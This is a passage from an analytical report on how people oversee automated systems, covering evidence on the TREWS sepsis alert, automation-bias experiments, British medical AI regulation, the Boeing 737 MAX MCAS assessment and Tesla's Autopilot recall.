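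Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die than the others. After adjustment for symptoms and severity, their mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or about 19 per cent lower in relative terms. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that the difference was 4.5 points among patients the system had also flagged as high risk.

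The TREWS study compared patients whose alerts received a prompt response with patients whose alerts received a late response or none. It did not compare hospitals with and without TREWS, so it does not show that the system reduced deaths by 19 per cent. The researchers also did not assign clinicians to respond promptly or slowly. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review of sepsis research, cautions that other differences between the groups may therefore explain part of the result.

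Staffing could be one such difference. Suppose the alert has no effect on survival. 1,000 patients have alerts on well-staffed shifts and 1,000 on busy ones. On the well-staffed shifts, clinicians confirm 800 alerts promptly and 12 per cent of patients die. On the busy shifts, they confirm 400 promptly and 18 per cent die. Mortality is then 14 per cent among all patients with a prompt response (168 of 1,200) and 16.5 per cent among the rest (132 of 800). Prompt confirmation appears to save lives, but better staffing is the cause of the lower mortality. Adjusting for how ill the patients were would not remove this difference.

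The bias could also make prompt confirmation seem less beneficial than it is, if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. The adjustment should remove some of this bias, but only to the extent that the records include what the clinician saw.

Several of the study's authors had financial ties to Bayesian Health, a company that sells clinical AI, and to the drug company Basilea, according to Medical Xpress. These ties make independent replication more valuable, though they don't invalidate the result. By contrast, the 2021 study of the Epic model came from a customer rather than the vendor.

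The commentary that criticised the Epic model attributes much of TREWS's better record to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it. Their involvement may well have helped. However, the Epic studies measured how many septic patients the model identified, while the TREWS result concerns patients the alert had already identified. The two sets of figures therefore cannot show which system is more accurate or would save more lives in the same hospital.

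*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes what 20 clinicians at one community hospital told interviewers about working with TREWS. Every ward had already had the system for six months when the study began, so these clinicians had used the alerts in practice, unlike participants in a typical summative test. Interviews can show why clinicians trust or ignore an alert, but not how often they are right to do so.

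A stronger design would assign the alert at random and compare outcomes for all patients, including those the model misses. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies measured the effects of an alert in real care. One was a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, where 68 per cent of septic patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 per cent under usual care. This is good evidence that the alert changed what clinicians did. Faster antibiotics should help patients with sepsis, but a trial also has to measure deaths and the harm from giving antibiotics to patients who didn't need them.

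### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

None of these studies measured how often clinicians accepted a false alert or relaxed because there was no alert. Experimenters can test this by giving clinicians wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, considers a study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. In fact the experimenters had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating:

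| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below baseline.

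More recent work has moved from fixed images to live conversation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, tested a voice-based system that offered suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient. It also found a sign of overreliance. This setting is closer to practice because an early suggestion can influence which questions the physician asks next. If she never asks about a symptom, she may not learn what would have exposed the mistake.

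These experiments cannot establish how often such errors occur in hospitals. The suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong far more often than a hospital should tolerate from a real product, and no patient's health depended on the answers. It is uncertain whether the experiments overstate or understate the error rate, because radiologists may be more careful with real patients but less careful after months of good advice from an AI system.

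A manufacturer's summative test with 15 participants will often miss a rare use error, but if the test includes some wrong advice, it would almost certainly reveal an error that experienced users make half the time. Showing users the reasons for the advice doesn't replace such a test. According to the article on medical education, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

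### British proposals for monitoring

On 10 September, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published recommendations to the British government on how to regulate medical AI after it goes on sale. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up the commission. The recommendations do not bind the government, which plans to respond separately.

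The Commission argued that current regulation suits products that change little and that a regulator can assess at one point in time, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. AI products may change quickly and perform differently depending on the hospital and its staff. The Commission therefore recommended continuous monitoring in real use throughout a device's life, public access to safety information, and tougher powers to protect patients, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*.

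The differences between hospitals in the Epic studies support the case for monitoring, but monitoring takes considerable work. Four large health systems had to extract months of scores, decide when each patient's sepsis began and analyse the results, and a small hospital may have nobody who can do this. According to the minutes of one meeting, the National AI Commission discussed health care providers' ability to monitor products and how to give staff better feedback on the incidents they report.

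Monitoring only the model's accuracy would miss changes in how people use it. For example, clinicians might confirm 60 per cent of sepsis alerts in January and 20 per cent in June. The model may have become less accurate, in which case they are right to dismiss more alerts, or they may have grown tired of the alerts. The hospital can tell which only by checking how many patients whose alerts were dismissed turned out to have sepsis. If the vendor holds the alert records and the hospital holds the records of patient outcomes, they would have to share data.

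The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems in England's health service, replied on the day the Commission reported with *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (Taylor, 2026). Its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, agreed that no single organisation can manage the risks of AI, and particularly welcomed a recommendation that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on including human factors when they develop, design and test AI devices. Such guidance could lead to better tests before sale, but its effect will depend on whether the MHRA checks that manufacturers have followed it.

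HSSIB has also begun investigating ambient voice technology in hospitals, and says the safety implications are not fully understood. This software listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes, which a clinician is supposed to correct. If the clinician approves a draft without changes, it may be accurate, or she may not have read it closely. To tell which, investigators would need to compare a sample of approved notes with what the patient and clinician said.

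## Boeing 737 MAX: untested assumptions about pilots

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, was conventional automation, not AI. Unlike a sepsis alert, which a clinician can ignore, MCAS adjusted the aircraft's tail by itself, and the pilots had to notice and stop it if it was wrong. Boeing's safety assessment assumed they would. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS soon after take-off. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

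### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. During design, Boeing found that these engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added MCAS to counter this tendency. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail, to bring the nose down.

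Pilots also adjust, or "trim", the stabilizer themselves using electric switches on the control wheel. These switches could stop or reverse an MCAS movement, but if the measured angle was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

### The hazard rating and the assumptions behind it

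Before certification, a manufacturer lists the ways a system can fail and rates each one as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. Boeing rated a mistaken MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it was unlikely and could reduce the crew's control or increase their workload. In March 2016, Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall at low speed. Pilots evaluated the hazards again in a simulator, and Boeing kept the rating.

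The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, examined the basis for this rating. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing made: that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with normal use of the controls; that this would take no exceptional skill or strength; that they would immediately re-trim to relieve any heavy force on the control column; and that they would carry out the emergency procedures they had memorised.

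Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. In its flight-test guide, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that "the pilot will take immediate action" to reduce such forces. In a 1988 circular on safety analysis, it let them assume that crews would respond appropriately to a failure if, among other conditions, they designed the controls and warnings to minimise crew errors.

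The FAA tells test pilots to allow about one second to recognise a fault and one to three seconds to react to it, so that they don't respond unrealistically fast. Manufacturers seem to have turned this guidance into a design assumption that any pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. An international panel of regulators questioned the guidance in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) quotes the details in *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023).

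A test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, whereas an airline pilot on a routine flight isn't expecting a fault at all. The panel found no studies to support the FAA's figures. It cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even when they expected the event.

The assumption that pilots would stop a mistaken activation at once also reduced the pressure to make MCAS itself more reliable. Under that assumption, a mistaken activation was only a major hazard, so the manufacturer didn't have to meet the stricter requirements for hazardous or catastrophic failures.

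### What the simulator test left out

Boeing did test its assumptions with pilots in an engineering simulator. The testers moved the stabilizer at the same speed and for the same length of time as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the control column getting heavier and notice the nose dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate how pilots responded to the stabilizer's movement, whatever caused it.

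This approach could let one test cover many causes, but it works only if the cause produces no other symptoms. The aircraft uses the angle of attack to correct its airspeed and altitude readings, so a false angle makes the captain's instruments disagree with the first officer's. It can also set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure, so the pilots in its test experienced none of these alerts. Boeing also did not include them in the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed.

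The testers could have simulated the fault at its source, as nuclear test teams do with failed instruments, by feeding a false angle-of-attack reading into the simulator and letting it affect the systems that depend on it.

Boeing also underestimated repeated activations. Its engineers and test pilots discussed them during development and judged them no worse than a single activation because they assumed the pilot would fully reverse each movement. A panel that the FAA set up after the crashes tested repeated activations in a simulator. According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), the pilot at the controls had to pay considerable attention and use the trim switches repeatedly to keep control of the aircraft's pitch.

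### What the crews faced

The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with a different crew who landed safely. The table compares Boeing's test with all three flights, using the NTSB's summary of the preliminary accident reports:

| | Boeing's test | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two angle-of-attack readings | Not simulated | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
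| Stick shaker | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Airspeed and altitude disagreement alerts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic nose-down movements | Simulated by the testers | Several | More than 20 | At least three |
| Outcome | Supported the "major" rating | Landed | Crashed | Crashed |

For the altitude alert, pilots were supposed to check their altimeter settings. For the airspeed alert, they were supposed to follow a checklist whose first steps they had to perform from memory. Both alerts were amber, and nothing on the display indicated which to deal with first. Neither procedure would have stopped MCAS. To do that, the pilots needed to follow the runaway stabilizer procedure, which involves cutting the electric power to the stabilizer's motor and trimming by hand.

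The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight eventually carried out all three procedures. They trimmed against several nose-down movements before the captain used the cutout switches. He then switched the trim power back on, the problem returned, and he cut the trim power again. Their flight shows that a crew could recover, but not that a typical crew would recover immediately. On the next flight, the crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements but did not fully reverse the last few.

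On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS moved the stabilizer for nine seconds, and the captain began to trim against it about three seconds after it stopped. He therefore took about 12 seconds to use the trim switches, three times the assumed four seconds, although he may have pulled on the column sooner.

His crew then used the cutout switches, as the procedure requires, but the stabilizer was still holding the nose down. On the 737 MAX, those switches also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so they had to turn a wheel by hand. The first officer tried the wheel and said it wasn't working. The flight data suggest that the crew restored electric power shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing's data later showed that turning the wheel could take more than 50 pounds of force, so its assumption about pilots' strength also looks doubtful.

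The Ethiopian crash also shows the limits of relying on instructions. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The FDA also treats instructions as the last choice of remedy for medical devices.

Experts disagree about how responsible the crews were. Chesley Sullenberger, the airline captain who landed a jet on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that other crews probably would not have done very differently, and that the startle effect is "real, and huge" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). The FAA's board thought both crews might not have understood the trim system well enough, perhaps because of their airlines' training. It also accepted that Boeing's estimate of pilot error, though possibly reasonable before the accidents,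 had been optimistic.

Better training might have saved both flights, but Boeing sold the aircraft worldwide, so its assessment had to cover the pilots its customers employed. Each of the three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would fail, but they show that Boeing could not safely assume an immediate, correct response.

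### Employees who act for the regulator

Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorises a unit of an aircraft manufacturer's own employees to make some certification decisions on its behalf, overseen by FAA staff. On the IEEE scale, this is closest to internal review because the employees, who may be technically excellent, work for the company whose product they are approving.

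In April 2019, the US Secretary of Transportation created a committee of five experts to review the FAA's certification process. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) gives the most detailed defence of delegation. The FAA initially kept 58 of the MAX project's 93 certification plans and delegated the other 35. It kept the flight control system, including MCAS, and delegated it to Boeing only after several years of design review. The committee concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the process and that the FAA had chosen its level of involvement appropriately.

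The committee considers delegation an effective way for the FAA to use its limited staff where they most improve safety. It warns that dismantling the delegation system could endanger American aviation's safety record. As evidence, it cites a fall in the air carrier fatality rate from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in 2019.

That record is impressive, but it is weak evidence about delegation because many other things, including technology and training, improved over the same period. The 2019 figure also can't include the two MAX crashes, although both happened in that fiscal year. With about a billion American passengers a year, 346 deaths would have raised the rate by roughly 35 per 100 million. The crashes involved foreign airlines, so a rate based on American carriers misses failures of American certification that kill people elsewhere.

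The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is much more critical. Its Democratic staff investigated for 18 months, collecting an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen official interviews. They blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which they attributed to regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the industry it was supposed to regulate. They saw two crashes of a compliant aircraft model within five months as proof that the regulatory system is fundamentally flawed.

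The members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, and the FAA participants had not worked on the MAX certification. They took no position on whether delegation is desirable in general, but asked whether Boeing's unit and the FAA had communicated well enough as MCAS changed from a "relatively benign" function into a much more aggressive one. They also suggested making the delegation process less bureaucratic so that it would not stifle such communication.

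The three groups also differ over how well the existing rules worked. The special committee asked a range of experts whether certifying the MAX as a new aircraft, rather than as an amended 737, would have made it safer, and they consistently said no. The international panel agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for changed aircraft, but found that the process didn't adequately address human factors or the combined effect of many changes. It also found that the FAA had applied some available methods only partially, or not at all. The panel's criticism is more useful than the experts' answer, because a new certification based on the same assumptions about pilots could have repeated the mistake.

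The House staff had the most evidence about how Boeing and the FAA behaved, but they worked for one party's members, and Congress itself had authorised the delegation system. The special committee had less investigative reach. It described its approach as collaborative and said its mandate was not to find fault, so its approval of the FAA's conduct deserves less weight than its specific criticisms.

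The special committee reported that FAA rules did not require tests of MCAS that combined mechanical and human failures. It recommended testing multiple failures with trained pilots who resemble those who will fly the aircraft. It also asked the FAA and industry to address concerns about undue pressure on company employees who act for the regulator.

Delegation probably doesn't explain the whole failure. Boeing and FAA staff both concluded that a malfunctioning MCAS would look like a runaway stabilizer, which pilots had trained to handle. If FAA employees had done all the work, they would have had the same guidance and might well have accepted the same test. More independence would have helped only if the reviewers had also questioned the assumption, though reviewers whose employer wasn't trying to sell the aircraft would have had less reason to accept it.

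### The Technical Advisory Board

The FAA created a Technical Advisory Board to check the redesign of MCAS. Its members were experts not routinely involved in certifying the aircraft, and their job was to challenge the assumptions of both Boeing and the FAA's own certification office. The board reviewed the design, the software, the ways the new system could fail, the emergency procedures and the pilots' training, and reported to the head of the FAA's certification service.

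Of the 12 board members the FAA lists, eight worked for the FAA, two for the Volpe Center (a Department of Transportation research centre), one for NASA and one for the US Air Force. They included test pilots, software and safety engineers, and Janeen Kochan, a psychologist and former airline captain who had studied pilots' reactions to unexpected events. The board was therefore independent of Boeing's management and of the original project, but not of the FAA, which had approved the first design.

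The board was less independent in its methods. Its members relied on material that Boeing presented and flew Boeing's engineering simulator, using scenarios from Boeing's test plan along with some of their own. The simulator didn't move or reproduce cockpit noise. Its trim wheel didn't feel like the real one, so the board could not test whether pilots were strong enough to turn it. Instead, the board accepted a Boeing report, based on flight tests, that concluded the forces were manageable.

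The redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once per high-angle event, and it can't move the stabilizer farther than the pilots can counteract with the control column. With these changes, safety depends less on pilots recognising a mistaken activation and reacting to it quickly.

The board found the new design safe and compliant, provided that Boeing or the FAA completed 11 actions before the aircraft returned to service. They completed all 11. One action required Boeing to analyse combined failures of the trim system and the spoilers, the panels on the wings that reduce lift. Boeing had studied these failures but had not formally included them in its analysis of the whole aircraft.

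The board also identified eight actions that could wait until after the aircraft returned to service, and four were still open when it reported in November 2020. One open action was to give the airspeed and angle-of-attack alerts a suitable priority, so that pilots would know what to do first. Boeing had made a repeat of the original failure much less likely but had not fully solved the problem of competing alerts. Another open action was to analyse airline training worldwide, because the board could not verify what training pilots in other countries received.

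One favourable review may also not be enough. In May 2019, the board examined the software records and reported no problems with the development process, but it assumed that the requirements for the whole system were complete. Later safety analysis led Boeing to change those requirements and add more cross-checks between the two flight control computers, so the board had to evaluate a new version.

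### The NTSB's recommendations and their status

On 26 September 2019, the NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations:

| Number | What the NTSB asked the FAA to do |
|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Make Boeing reconsider every 737 MAX safety assessment that assumed immediate and correct action by pilots, taking account of all possible alerts, and improve the design, procedures or training where necessary |
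| A-19-11 | Require the same for all other airliners certified in the United States |
| A-19-12 | Tell foreign regulators about A-19-11 and encourage them to consider it |
| A-19-13 | Develop robust methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to serious failures |
| A-19-14 | Write those methods into regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance permits |
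| A-19-15 | Develop design standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots more clearly what has failed and what matters most |
| A-19-16 | Require such tools on airliners |

A-19-13 is probably the most important recommendation for human-factors assessment, because without an agreed method each manufacturer can decide for itself what counts as a realistic test. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found no way to estimate the probability of human error for a particular design, but the NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019. Predictions in the nuclear experiments varied widely, which suggests some caution, and tests with representative pilots are likely to be more reliable than predictions alone.

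The NTSB cannot compel the FAA to act. Aerospace America reported at the time that an FAA spokesman welcomed the recommendations and promised to review them. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, the board monitors each recommendation until it is closed, which usually takes several years. It publishes the results in a database called CAROL. The official status of the seven recommendations in 2026 is unconfirmed.

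The MCAS redesign addressed part of A-19-10, but GAMA's human-factors working group wrote in May 2023 that there was still no guidance on validating assumptions about crew behaviour in hazard assessments. That implies that the FAA had not yet completed A-19-13 and A-19-14. The group proposed that industry develop the validation methods. Manufacturers have the necessary expertise, but if they also write the standard for judging their own assumptions, the FAA will need to review it critically.

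Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Several provisions, which GAMA quotes, deal directly with the faults in the MCAS assessment:

| Section | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 115 | New FAA rules must make manufacturers of amended airliners assess the safety of each significant change, using realistic pilot response times, and update the assessment after later significant changes |
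| 119 | Manufacturers must base assumed response times on tests, analysis or other technical validation, and take account of scientific consensus |
| 124 | The FAA must develop human-factors training for its staff |
| 128 | Operational evaluations must use airline pilots with varying levels of experience, including pilots from foreign airlines |

Section 115 would have suited MCAS, which Boeing altered during development without changing its hazard rating. Section 128 should help address the difference between test pilots and airline pilots.

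Section 119 may be weaker than it looks. The FAA must first hold an expert review and then issue whatever regulations it considers necessary in response. The requirement for realistic response times takes effect only after those regulations are issued, so slow rulemaking would delay it.

In December 2022, the FAA published a draft revision of its 1988 circular on safety analysis, partly to align it with European guidance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency had published a memorandum on human factors in hazard assessments earlier that year. Regulators can use such documents to tell manufacturers to justify their assumptions about pilots, but someone still has to check that the justification includes a test with a failed sensor, the resulting alerts and pilots who don't know what is coming.

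## Tesla Autopilot: whether a completed recall changed driver behaviour

Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps a set speed and distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The system interprets camera images with machine learning, so unlike MCAS it is AI. It is "Level 2" automation, so the driver must supervise it constantly. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Tesla has repeatedly said Autopilot needs a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel.

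In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not keep drivers attentive. By the end of 2025, almost 99 per cent of the cars had received the remedy, a software update. No published evidence settles whether their drivers now pay more attention.

### What the investigators found

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating in August 2021 after 11 incidents involving Teslas using Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, in June 2022.

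NHTSA investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). They excluded 489 for reasons such as insufficient data, another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot being off. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. These included all 13 fatal crashes among the 467. In another 145, the car lost grip and left the road, typically in the wet. In the other 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident, by moving the wheel. Cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering.

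To judge whether drivers had been paying attention, the investigators estimated how long each hazard had been visible before impact. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results for 109 frontal crashes with enough data. An attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact in 59 of them, and at least ten seconds before in 19. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with data on drivers' reactions, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. The drivers had still satisfied Autopilot's checks on their engagement.

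This is strong evidence that the checks could not ensure attention. It doesn't show how often Autopilot users stop watching the road, because a sample of crashes leaves out drivers who looked up in time. NHTSA gave no comparable figures for manual driving, where some drivers also crash without braking. Although the agency is independent of Tesla's management and funding, it depended on Tesla for much of its evidence. For the 510 most recent crashes, it relied mainly on the company's written accounts and had video and data logs for only some.

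NHTSA compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that did much of the driving. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" could lead them to trust the system too much.

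### What the recall changed and how NHTSA counts completion

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), filed on 12 December 2023, covers 2,031,220 vehicles with Autosteer, including Model S cars built as early as October 2012. Tesla issued the recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It accepted that Autosteer's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse, but did not accept NHTSA's account of the crashes. NHTSA later wrote that its analysis "aligns with" Tesla's conclusion, but the two agreed only that the controls might be insufficient.

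The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes:

| Problem | Change | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers don't realise that they have cancelled Autosteer | Optional setting in which one pull of the stalk starts Autopilot, and steering against it cancels cruise control too | Off by default on cars already sold; drivers can reverse it |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls | Drivers can still engage it there |
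| Drivers disengage as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring just after activation | Tesla later altered the sensitivity |
| Drivers stop paying attention during a trip | One-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements | Depends on Autopilot detecting the inattention |
| Drivers miss the alerts | Larger text, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

Most of these changes are warnings or penalties, and Tesla could have done more to remove the hazard through design. The company says it designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, except when drivers use a separate city-streets feature, but the remedy did not restrict Autosteer to those highways. The single-pull setting comes closest to removing a hazard because it stops the car from continuing at speed after the driver unknowingly cancels Autosteer, but owners have to find it in a menu.

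Tesla sent the update over the air, so most owners didn't need to visit a workshop. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows 1,821,966 vehicles remedied in the first quarter of 2024 and 2,007,492 by the fourth quarter of 2025, or 98.8 per cent. A vehicle counts as remedied if the manufacturer has fixed it, found on inspection that it needs no fix, or returned it to inventory.

Counting completed recalls is reasonable for replacement airbags, which work whatever the owner does. For Autopilot, this method counts a car the same whether or not the single-pull setting is on and whether or not the driver heeds the larger warnings.

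A completed recall may not fix the problem, even when no driver is involved. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo's recall of robotaxi software that could let vehicles drive past stopped school buses. Waymo had reported that every affected vehicle had the update by 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after that date.

### Why NHTSA reopened the question

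On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed EA22-002 and opened a recall query, RQ24-009, to assess whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes involving cars that already had the new software. Nine were frontal collisions, six followed a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override. NHTSA recorded no injuries in these crashes.

These crashes show that the remedy did not eliminate any of the three types, but they do not show whether it made them rarer. Between August 2022 and August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same types, or about 17 a month. Twenty crashes in the four and a half months after the recall began is four to five a month. This difference does not establish a 75 per cent improvement, because the update reached cars gradually, the count was preliminary, and NHTSA didn't publish how many miles the updated cars had driven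 on Autopilot.

NHTSA also tested cars at its own research centre. It compared the old and new software with the driver-facing camera blocked and could find no difference in when the warnings began. The comparison doesn't show how the new software performs when the camera has a clear view. The testers also found that they could change the single-pull setting while driving.

Tesla had meanwhile released other updates, including one to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, without making them part of the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to get away with "the least possible remedy". The optional setting is consistent with his claim, but Tesla's motives are difficult to judge without its internal records.

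NHTSA asked for many of those records in a 17-question letter dated 6 May 2024. For each of the five changes, it asked which human-factors principles Tesla had applied, how Tesla had validated the design (including any tests with human participants), and whether Tesla had predicted what percentage of crashes the change would prevent. It also asked Tesla to list every job related to human factors in Autopilot's development and to explain why any of those jobs no longer existed.

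NHTSA also asked about actual use. It requested weekly mileage and counts of hands-on-wheel warnings for cars with and without the remedy, along with drivers' strikes and suspensions. For each crash, it asked how long before impact the last warning had appeared.

NHTSA received Tesla's first response on 1 July 2024. Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it, so there is no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). An NHTSA extension notice (2024) gave Tesla until 28 August to answer the question about its use of human-factors science. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Tesla tried any of the five changes on drivers before releasing them.

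NHTSA does not appear to have published an outcome for RQ24-009. Whether the query is still formally open is unconfirmed.

### How drivers adapt to reminders

The best public evidence on Autopilot's reminders comes from before the recall. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab followed 14 people who had never used partial automation (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024, *Finding windows of opportunity*). Each received about an hour and a half of training, then drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month while cameras recorded the driver and the road.

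At that time, Autopilot monitored the driver's attention only by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it sensed none for a while, it displayed a grey icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver still didn't respond, it added red icons and tones, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autosteer for the rest of the trip.

The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. Seventy-two warnings escalated, and 16 of these ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

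IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the rate of initial reminders rose by 26 per cent between the first week and the fourth, while the rate of escalations fell by 64 per cent. Video showed that, around the alerts, drivers spent more time looking away, doing other things and driving with both hands off the wheel. They had learnt how long they could ignore the road before the alarms became unpleasant, so an analyst who saw only the fall in escalations could wrongly conclude that they had become more attentive.

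Warning counts can also make drivers look worse than they are. In about half the alerts, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough for the sensor. The counts NHTSA requested from Tesla would therefore be hard to interpret without video. A fall in warnings after the recall could mean that drivers were watching the road more, or that they had become quicker at nudging the wheel.

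The suspension policy may also miss drivers who nudge the wheel just in time. Drivers receive a strike when an alert escalates or when they get frequent warnings. The second condition may catch some who nudge the wheel in time, depending on how many warnings Tesla considers frequent.

Mueller is fairly hopeful, saying that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but that better safeguards are needed to turn this change into real attention. Nudging the steering wheel should be less likely to stop the reminders if a camera tracks the driver's gaze. The study can't show whether Tesla's camera achieves this, because the software studied dated from 2021 and 2022, when Autopilot did not use the camera to monitor drivers.

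Drivers using another manufacturer's system behaved similarly. IIHS and the AgeLab lent 29 volunteers a 2017 Volvo for four weeks each. The car had Pilot Assist, which, like Autopilot, steers within the lane. Some volunteers drove before two software updates, some between them and some after both. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group's cars had updated attention reminders, and its drivers did not become more distracted, but they were distracted more than 30 per cent of the time throughout. The researchers could not say whether the update made any difference, partly because they had recruited only frequent highway drivers for the third group.

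Ten of the 20 volunteers in an earlier IIHS study used lane centring, according to CleanTechnica (2020). After a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start (IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*).

These samples are small, and drivers who know they are being filmed may behave better than usual. But the studies followed drivers for weeks, long enough to record how they adapted.

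### Crashes per mile

Crashes may be easier to measure than attention. Tesla publishes crash rates for driving with and without Autopilot, typically as miles driven per deployment of an airbag or similar device, such as a seat-belt pretensioner. This measure has some advantages, since the car records deployments automatically, nobody has to judge how serious the crash was, and the same definition applies whether Autopilot was on or off.

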